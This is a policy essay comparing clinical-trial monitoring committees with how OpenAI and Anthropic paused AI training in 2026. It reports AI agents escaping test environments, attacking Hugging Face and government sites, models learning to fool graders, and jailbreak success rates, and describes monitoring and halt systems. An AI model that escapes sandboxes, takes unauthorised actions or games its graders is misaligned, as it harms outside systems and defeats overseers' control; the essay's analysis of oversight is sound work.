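The US government has so far relied on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Officials would use a classified set of hacking tests to decide which models the order covers, as *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* explains.

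Thirty days is long enough to learn a lot about a model, but the period is tied to release. The order would not cover a model the company keeps for its own use, and in the evaluator's case release might be half a year away.

By August the government had worked out how it would vet the models and decided to keep the method secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might choose to take part would know the details. Hiding the tests themselves is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. The case for hiding who decides what happens when a model fails seems weaker.

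In late September, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The audits are external as well as internal, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu's (2026) summary of the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", may therefore prove too harsh. As it stands, a company that ignored an auditor's warning would break its commitment without breaking the law.

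### Proposals for pausing together

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is an argument for developers to stop together. The best-developed plan for doing so predates all of these laws. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all the leading developers should pause the relevant work.

Under the scheme, a company whose model fails the test stops training it and delays any planned training runs. It holds back the model's release, restricts access to similar models that are on sale, and stops publishing related research. Other developers are told the result and do the same with their own similar models. The company isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard.

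The developer could tell the other companies about the evaluator's result directly, announce it publicly, or inform a third party that passes it on. Alaga and Schuett see advantages in using a third party, which could be an auditor that tests several companies' models. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law, and going through an auditor could reduce that risk. The auditor would also be well placed to notice the same ability emerging in two companies' models, much as a single committee monitoring all of a drug's trials can notice a pattern across them.

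The scheme has four proposed versions, which differ in how much they force companies to do. The weakest relies on public pressure. In the second, companies agree to pause under certain conditions, and in the third, they accept the verdict of a shared auditor. In the strongest, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and say this is one of the most difficult parts of their scheme. A low threshold would stop the industry over trivial results, while a high one could miss a real danger. They also don't define what makes two models "similar". If the evaluator's model learned to hack from a new training method, a rival's larger model trained without that method might be harmless, while a smaller one trained with it might be dangerous.

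Experts seem to like the general idea of pausing. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. But almost anyone could agree with that statement, because each person can decide what counts as sufficient.

They also suggest that companies plan for pauses, for instance by keeping other projects ready to use the idle computers and by not promising release dates. This would help whatever the threshold, because a pause is much easier to order if it doesn't leave thousands of expensive chips unused.

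### Proposals for a stronger outside body

Other proposals would give the decision to a regulator. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines how the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices and recommends similar approval stages for powerful AI models. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that its work is safe enough to continue, whereas under the companies' frameworks work normally continues until someone shows that it is too dangerous. The FDA can also put a drug trial on hold, and a regulator with that power over AI could stop a training run without the company's consent.

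An AI regulator would have no equivalent of a placebo-controlled trial to base its decisions on, so it might approve nearly everything or nearly nothing.

Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments were good enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, "embedded evaluators", speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint, and some control over the pace of the most advanced work.

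Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees, and Anthropic has already begun to use them. They could avoid the delay that made METR's review too slow for emergencies, because they might see the hacking result on the day it appeared. They would be much like the independent statistician who prepares reports for a trial committee. But they would also need an equivalent of that committee, someone outside the company who was required to hear their findings.

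A planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might be such a body. Its model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that most American brokerage firms must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

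This arrangement has a clear advantage over a trial committee, whose sponsor usually pays it and can dismiss it. A body funded by a whole industry doesn't depend on any one company. It could still become too friendly to its members as a group, especially if there were only five or six of them. FINRA's authority also depends on the rule that a brokerage must join before it can do business with the public. An AI authority that companies were free to leave would have little power over a company determined to continue.

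A much simpler idea is to let ordinary staff stop the work. On Toyota's production lines, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody fixes the fault in time. An evaluator with a similar power could halt a training run for a day while more senior people looked at the result. The developer could usually resume from the latest checkpoint. With one false alarm a month, the developer would lose about 3% of the run's time. That seems a small loss, though evaluators might hesitate to use the power if colleagues blamed them for every lost day.

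None of the routes at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives an evaluator this power in writing.

### The case against outside pauses

American executives and officials who object to a pause most often cite competition with China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also says that AI will bring great benefits, and that his company, Anthropic, would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that the company had asked for a way to slow down or pause, but had a similar worry that acting alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

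Amodei's company would lose money if a regulator stopped its work, which is a reason to examine his argument but not to dismiss it. The argument is strongest against a long halt to all advanced AI, and the evaluator's result calls for a smaller step. If one company stops training one model for two weeks, it loses at most about two weeks of whatever lead it has, and it may lose less if its staff can work on other projects. Theft of the model would reduce that lead far more, because a rival state would gain the hacking skills without having to develop them. Amodei himself distinguishes between stopping and slowing down, and by the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

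Frequent pauses, however, would put a company at a serious disadvantage. If a committee stopped its work for two weeks every two months, the company would lose almost a quarter of its time, and competitors without such a committee would soon overtake it. The objection about competition therefore depends partly on how often the committee raises false alarms. Competition is also a reason to include China in the arrangement. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but it would not necessarily be used to report test results.

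Some critics worry more about the leading companies than about China. Jeremy Howard, an Australian computer scientist, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build advanced models. Start-ups often can't afford the lawyers, testers and paperwork that a licence requires. Large companies can, and they can also supply most of the experts who write the rules.

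Coordinated pausing could have the same effect, though less obviously. If the industry leader's model fails a test and every company with a similar model has to stop, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts, and the companies that were catching up are held back by a problem found in the leader's model. Those companies would have good reason to be suspicious if the leader had also helped to define "similar".

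Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic also wants to spare small companies unnecessary work. But a small company can still train a dangerous model if it has enough computing power or a good enough method. An evaluator who made the same discovery there might have no framework to follow, no board committee to appeal to, and nobody in government expecting a report.

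## Case histories from AI: the training pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons more than once. One of these pauses, over OpenAI's model Astra, began with test results. Three others followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions outside their test environments. Anthropic described the last one as a precaution. Each time, the company that trained the models decided what to stop and set the terms for resuming.

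| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | First full public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | An incident | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Incidents | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL for several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra's test results | Internal work with Astra that lacked tighter security | 7 August |
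| OpenAI, September | An incident | Training and running its most capable models | 25 September |
| Anthropic, from November | A decision to raise its own standards | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | 30 November |

### Astra: a pause over test results

When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra on 7 August, it had only a few days of test results and the opinions of unnamed experts. Its framework would have required a halt only on stronger evidence. Monitoring committees similarly require less proof of harm than of benefit to stop a trial.

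OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

OpenAI gave the news to Axios and published it on the same day. An official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the White House of its "plans to delay the release", so the company had apparently made the decision before telling the government. OpenAI's posts about Astra do not say who made the decision, though under the company's framework it was presumably the chief executive.

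More evidence arrived over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built the newer test of 20 Chrome flaws, on which Astra also did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

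The August alarm was therefore correct. If OpenAI had waited for the full evidence, Astra would have spent those weeks in environments that the company considered too weak for it.

The decision to resume is harder to assess. OpenAI restarted its large RL run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, and by 8 September, according to Fortune (2026), it had begun releasing the model. It gave two main kinds of evidence that this was safe:

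- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI had further safeguards behind them.
- In simulations based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did.

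These are large improvements, but the people who designed the tests worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. In August OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. In its September post, it mentioned outside attempts to break the safeguards but gave no findings from any named agency or organisation, and deferred further detail to a document due at launch.

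Astra is also an imperfect test of how a developer reacts to a capability surprise, because OpenAI had already stopped some of Astra's training after the July incident. Pausing more of it in August was probably easier than interrupting a project running at full speed.

### OpenAI's July pause

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack on Hugging Face to 20 July. Outside investigators later found that agents had been attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. So for about nine days, nobody at OpenAI who could have stopped the agents knew about the attack.

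Once it knew, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job separately. The two-week halt in RL began in late July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that other research and work on customer products continued.

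At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff mentioned that the company was slowing research to improve security. The public learned the length and scope of the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders could judge the decision but not influence it.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes them, by OpenAI's account, as part of a broader tightening as models become more capable. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI stopped the riskiest jobs immediately after the incident, and it is hard to believe it would have done so that week anyway.

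### The 30-minute rule

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run and test in which a model used tools. In the multi-stage system it announced in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

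OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting such activity. If a critical security breach seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. They should therefore have cleared or stopped it within an hour of detection.

Unlike most of the companies' other procedures, the rule requires staff to stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong, and they need not wait for the chief executive or a committee. It is the closest equivalent in these cases to the cord on Toyota's production lines. It also takes a fair amount of computing power, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to what the work it covers uses.

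Nolan (2026) calls the pause automatic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, but OpenAI describes it as something people have to carry out. It therefore depends on whether they are willing to interrupt a costly run in the middle of the night.

More importantly, the rule applies only when a model does something unauthorised, not when it shows a surprising capability. Astra's test results would not have triggered it, because a model that hacks a practice target when told to has done nothing unauthorised. OpenAI announced no comparable time limit for surprising test scores.

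OpenAI also did not announce a deadline for telling anyone outside the company. In the 18 August post, it promised a technical report on the July incident "in the coming weeks". The report appeared on 26 August, about five weeks after the discovery. OpenAI disclosed its conclusion about Astra within a day and the September incident within five days, so it can report quickly when it chooses to. Anthropic has since said that it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with clear criteria for what it reports and when, but it did not give any deadlines.

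### September: a second stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access got online during a test. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and attributed it to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that all use of its most capable models "remains stopped" and would not resume until the company had hardened its systems further.

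It is unclear exactly when the stop began. Carroll's wording suggests that it was already in force when it was announced. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, published by KQED, that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a separate disclosure that Friday about agents' behavior on US government websites during the summer. If the AP is right, the most capable models may have kept running for most of the five days after the incident. A committee assessing how quickly a developer reacts would want to establish the start time early.

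OpenAI said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. The company itself would decide when it had met these conditions. It also expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

The September incident is evidence about the earlier decision to resume, because at least one of the new protections OpenAI had declared good enough to carry on was inadequate. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its test environments and had restarted its large run on 28 August. An agent got out of one of those environments 23 days later, though it may have had nothing to do with that run.

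An independent committee might have made the same mistake, since it would have relied on the same engineers to say whether the environments were secure, but it would have had no financial reason to believe them.

### Anthropic's summer pauses, and its argument against pausing

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Gizmodo suggests that these cases might have gone unnoticed without OpenAI's announcement. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests.

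In response, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the RL environments (sets of training tasks) it considered higher-risk. Anthropic disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then the outside tests, its own tests and most of the RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Some news outlets reported simply that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models, which makes the pause sound broader than it was.

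On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its own pause, Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic argued that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause.

This argument has some merit. If a company can contain a dangerous model, a pause delays work and adds little safety, and OpenAI also let Astra work continue wherever security was good enough. The argument also doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's own pauses, because it was about whether more capable models made it necessary to stop. The pauses gave the company time to repair particular test environments and, as it told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026), to install real-time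 monitoring.

But some of Anthropic's RL was probably still on hold on 14 August, and readers of its argument had no way to know that. METR's October review also gives the argument little support, because it attributed the low risk that summer mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the safeguards.

Anthropic had previously stopped or reversed training without any outside incident. In February it discarded three days of an RL run after noticing that the model was learning to fool the graders, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty.

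These episodes suggest that short stops are a normal part of training and that a company can tolerate them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, which left faulty environments in use for longer. OpenAI's requirement that staff clear an alert "conclusively" may reduce this problem, but tired people who have seen many false alarms can still convince themselves within 30 minutes that a real alert is false.

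### The November delay and the waiting period

On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model before starting pretraining. If the company isn't satisfied by January, it will extend the delay.

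The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back full internal use of one frontier model. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had a lot to fix and perhaps should have started sooner.

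Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On the forum LessWrong, readers of the post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) debated whether the delay was real. One reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn, so Anthropic would have lost less ground by pausing.

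Archimedes' question has no public answer. To verify that a company had paused pretraining, an outsider would need its earlier schedule and records of how it used its computers. A trial sponsor can't fake a pause so easily, because dozens of hospitals would know whether they were still enrolling patients.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this waiting period as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei recommends a period of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

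If a company finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research for about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for two-thirds, and a 90-day wait for nearly all of it. Progress would slow by less than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors, which is plausible because Anthropic had floated its shares that month.

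Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies even when nobody has found a problem, like the planned pause between doses in an early drug trial. The pause in a drug trial ends with a review of the results, but Anthropic's, as announced, ends without one. Evaluators have time to discover a surprise, but nobody has to certify that they looked for one.

### What outside reviewers were asked to do

OpenAI brought in outsiders after the July incident. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. Platformer places those days in July and August and notes that OpenAI was under no obligation to make so much detail public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms:

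- They would answer seven questions about how the agents had behaved and why.
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were out of scope, as were earlier incidents during training.
- They took no payment from OpenAI.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report apart from a general description of the terms. They could tell readers whether it had removed anything important.

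The researchers read more than a thousand complete transcripts, far more than outsiders usually see. Fortune (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand.

OpenAI restarted its large RL run two days later. Nobody had asked the independent experts whether the company should pause, or whether its repairs were good enough to resume, though the timing could give the impression that they had examined the new safeguards and approved the restart. The experts did roughly what accident investigators do, whereas a monitoring committee advises on what should happen next.

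OpenAI did consult others about the repairs. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked the company's key findings and helped identify changes in technology and policy. Such advisers can improve a company's security, but they report to the company.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. But this review also came after the decisions. Anthropic was still planning it on 31 August, when most of the paused work had already resumed.

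The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such investigations would better explain what went wrong, but the developer would still decide whether to stop or resume training.

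### Restraint or discretion

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, pacing means developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. On this reading, the events of 2026 show that companies will stop themselves, since they gave up weeks of work in a close race and OpenAI stopped twice in three months.

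Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, welcomed the pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Gizmodo was harsher, accusing the leading developers of paying "lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and release models. On Gizmodo's reading, the pauses were voluntary.

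The record supports both readings, which are compatible because the first concerns what the companies did and the second concerns what anyone could have made them do. The companies also seem to have stopped when it was unusually easy to justify, because they had just suffered embarrassing incidents and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter calling for a way to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate and argued that without a pause even more of its researchers would have left. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

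Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of restraint because no incident forced it, but it is also the hardest pause for outsiders to verify.

OpenAI can also change the rules themselves. On 18 August, as Astra approached the Critical threshold, the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. It had good reasons to update a document written before such models existed, and it said the new version would cover more of the training process. But a trial's charter exists partly to prevent people who have seen the results from changing the procedures. Requiring an outside body to approve changes could let OpenAI improve its rules while making them harder to weaken.

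### A record written by the companies

Most of what is known about these pauses comes from the companies' own posts, and Anthropic has already had to correct one of its posts. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures and reported that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had said.

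Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections. They also show why even an honest first account is weak evidence when the company involved writes it quickly.

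Outsiders have sometimes detected possible incidents themselves. In September the research group Transluce reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th, and that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either report when Kahn and the Associated Press wrote about them. Outsiders can detect an incident this way only when an agent leaves traces on someone else's computers. A surprising test result leaves no such traces, so the public must rely on OpenAI's account of when Astra's first worrying score appeared and how long it took to reach someone senior.

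The published cases are also a biased sample, because companies have good reason to announce a pause, especially when they hope to reassure governments or future shareholders, but little reason to disclose that they saw an alarming result and carried on. Outsiders would learn of such a result only if a law required the company to report it or an employee came forward.

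## Which features carry over to AI development, tested on a worked case

In 2026, outside experts mostly examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's work after the companies had decided what to stop and when to resume. An AI monitoring committee would be involved before those decisions. But some trial committee rules work for reasons that don't apply to AI development, so copying them is not enough.

### The features compared

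The FDA's draft guidance gives four reasons why a committee should be independent of the sponsor. Independence keeps the sponsor's interests out of the committee's decisions and makes the members more objective. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI, where a single model can bring in billions of dollars. Independence also protects the sponsor from suspicion and lets a sponsor that hasn't seen the results change the trial without biasing it. An AI developer gets neither benefit because it sees its own test results.

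Developers have begun to copy the conflict-of-interest rules. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and disputes. According to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI新举措*, Anthropic is bringing in assessors from the consulting firm Accenture. As in a clinical trial, the company under review picked its reviewers.

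In a trial, the committee's private access to raw results keeps the sponsor from acting on early figures and means the committee doesn't depend on the sponsor's summary. Only the second benefit carries over to AI, and it requires very good access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House accord, which may well be true, since those commitments were weaker than Altman's pledge.

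The best substitute for blinding is a test that the training team never sees. If outsiders write the tasks and keep them secret, the team can't train the model to pass them or adjust its forecast to fit. The secrecy doesn't last, because the model has to run on the developer's computers and someone there could record the tasks. Outsiders would therefore need new tasks for each important test, which is expensive but possible.

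The reason for fixing a charter in advance applies fully to AI development. People who have seen an alarming score can find a reason why the rule shouldn't apply to it. Stelling and colleagues criticised one developer's framework for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary. A charter for AI should make it easy to add tests, because new dangers appear within months, but nobody should be able to remove a test or raise a threshold without the committee's consent.

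Stopping boundaries carry over badly because they depend on knowing what results chance alone would produce. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a looser version, in which a developer would need a regulator's permission to train a very large model and would have to forecast the model's capabilities at each checkpoint. If a result fell outside an agreed range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. In extreme cases, the regulator's board could force a pause, for example if a model a third of the way through training already matched the best in the world and seemed likely to improve much further.

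This plan gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because a forecast that is too low risks a pause and one that is too high requires them to pay for safeguards they don't need. Some developers would probably still forecast high to avoid surprises, but they would then have the stronger safeguards in place.

Trial committees tell the sponsor as little as possible because the trial may continue. An AI developer already knows the test result, so a committee has no reason to withhold information from it, only from everyone else, because details of a successful attack could help criminals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but someone other than the developer should decide when it ends.

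### No control group, and no consent

An AI test has no placebo group, but some medical findings don't need one either. According to the FDA draft, a single case can be enough to judge that a drug caused certain reactions, such as agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of white blood cells. Similarly, if a model breaks into a well-protected browser through a previously unknown flaw, evaluators don't need a comparison to know that it can do so.

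AI evaluators do need a comparison group to interpret a rise in a score. The FDA draft allows for trials with no control group that compare patients with records of earlier ones. Doctors can't re-treat those earlier patients, but AI evaluators can rerun last year's model with the same tools and tasks as the new one. If the old model's score has also risen, the new test setup explains part of the jump.

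Trial participants agree to take part and can leave, whereas the patients of a hospital whose computers an AI model shuts down have not agreed to anything. US regulations require a monitoring committee only for trials that enrol emergency patients without their consent. By the same reasoning, the case for a committee is stronger in AI development than in most drug trials.

Too much caution can also harm outsiders. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking skills would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses in their own systems. A committee could include people who would be harmed by either too much caution or too little, such as the head of security at a hospital group or an electricity company.

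### Rivals, secrets and scarce experts

Competitors can carry on while a developer pauses, so most pauses should be short. Longer pauses could use the coordinated scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which rivals with similar models also pause. Some companies would resist. The Chinese news site that published 杨's report reported in a September headline that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had refused to slow AI development but called for independent third-party evaluation. Companies that would reject a general slowdown might therefore support a committee that mainly checks results.

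A pause can also reveal sensitive information. Doctors who learn that a drug company halted a trial because of deaths can better protect patients on similar drugs. But if an AI developer halts work because a model has become an expert hacker, rivals learn that such a model is possible and thieves learn where to find one. OpenAI disclosed this capability in Astra the day after reaching its own conclusion about it.

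Planned pauses would help to hide pauses caused by alarming results. If every 100-day training run stopped for a day at each of five checkpoints, an outsider who noticed a one-day stop would learn nothing from it, and the developer would lose 5% of its time. A two-week pause would still attract attention. The committee could tell the government at once and the public only after the developer had secured the model. The public would have to trust the committee until then, which is a good reason to make its membership and rules public from the start.

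Few people can judge a frontier model and have no ties to a developer. If five developers each set up their own five-member committee, they would need 25 such people, while one shared committee of nine could serve all five companies. Its members would know the secrets of every competitor, so they would need strict confidentiality rules and a long gap after serving before they could work for any of the companies.

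Not every member has to be an expert on AI. Trial committees include statisticians and ethicists who have never treated the disease being studied. An AI monitoring committee could recruit from computer security, accident investigation or nuclear inspection, as long as two or three members understood how developers train and test models.

### When a committee is too slow

An AI agent can do serious damage before a committee can meet, even by video call, so something else has to stop the work first.

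The technology to halt models quickly already exists. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop. The slow part is therefore noticing the problem and deciding to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a time limit for handling unauthorised actions, and a committee's charter could set a similar one for surprising scores.

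*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a procedure for halting training runs in an imagined US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run. They would then have to justify it in writing, for example within an hour, and news of a credible threat would reach the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The official who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it.

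Governments have sped up warnings before. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system created in the United States in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other leaders. In its first year, the time these messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A spy or a disgruntled employee could halt work for no good reason. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not order one, but thinks this might be too slow in an emergency. Requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond the first hour limits the damage a saboteur could do. A few false stops seem worth accepting, but a developer should record who ordered each one.

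A quick hold also depends on quick detection, so it would have been useless during the nine days in July before OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face.

### Advice or orders

Trial committees can only give advice, but sponsors have strong reasons to take it, including that they will eventually need the FDA's permission to sell the drug. A company that ignored a warning about deaths would find that hard to justify to the agency. No American official decides whether a developer may train a model or use it internally, so AI developers would have much less reason to take the same advice.

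Advisory status has some advantages. The developer knows its systems best and remains responsible for them. Its staff may also speak more freely to a body that can't immediately cost the company millions of dollars. If every worrying result led to an order to stop, managers would be tempted to withhold doubtful ones.

Binding power is more useful when time is short or when the people at risk have no other protection. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give the project's board legal authority over major decisions. The board would have to approve each new stage, including the start of training and the first internal use, by more than a simple majority. Before each vote, technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next stage is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced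 than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), another Chinese news report, describes company guidelines that require a safety case before staff start or continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in its argument and write a "dissent report". Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover a problem that might invalidate the safety case, they must start a plan to pause all affected training.

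That last rule could cover a capability surprise if the safety case had assumed that the model was weak at hacking. The veto is also stronger than any power a trial committee has, because one doubtful reviewer can stop the work. But every reviewer works for OpenAI. Giving one outsider the same veto would be a small change to the guidelines, and perhaps the quickest way to give an outside committee real power.

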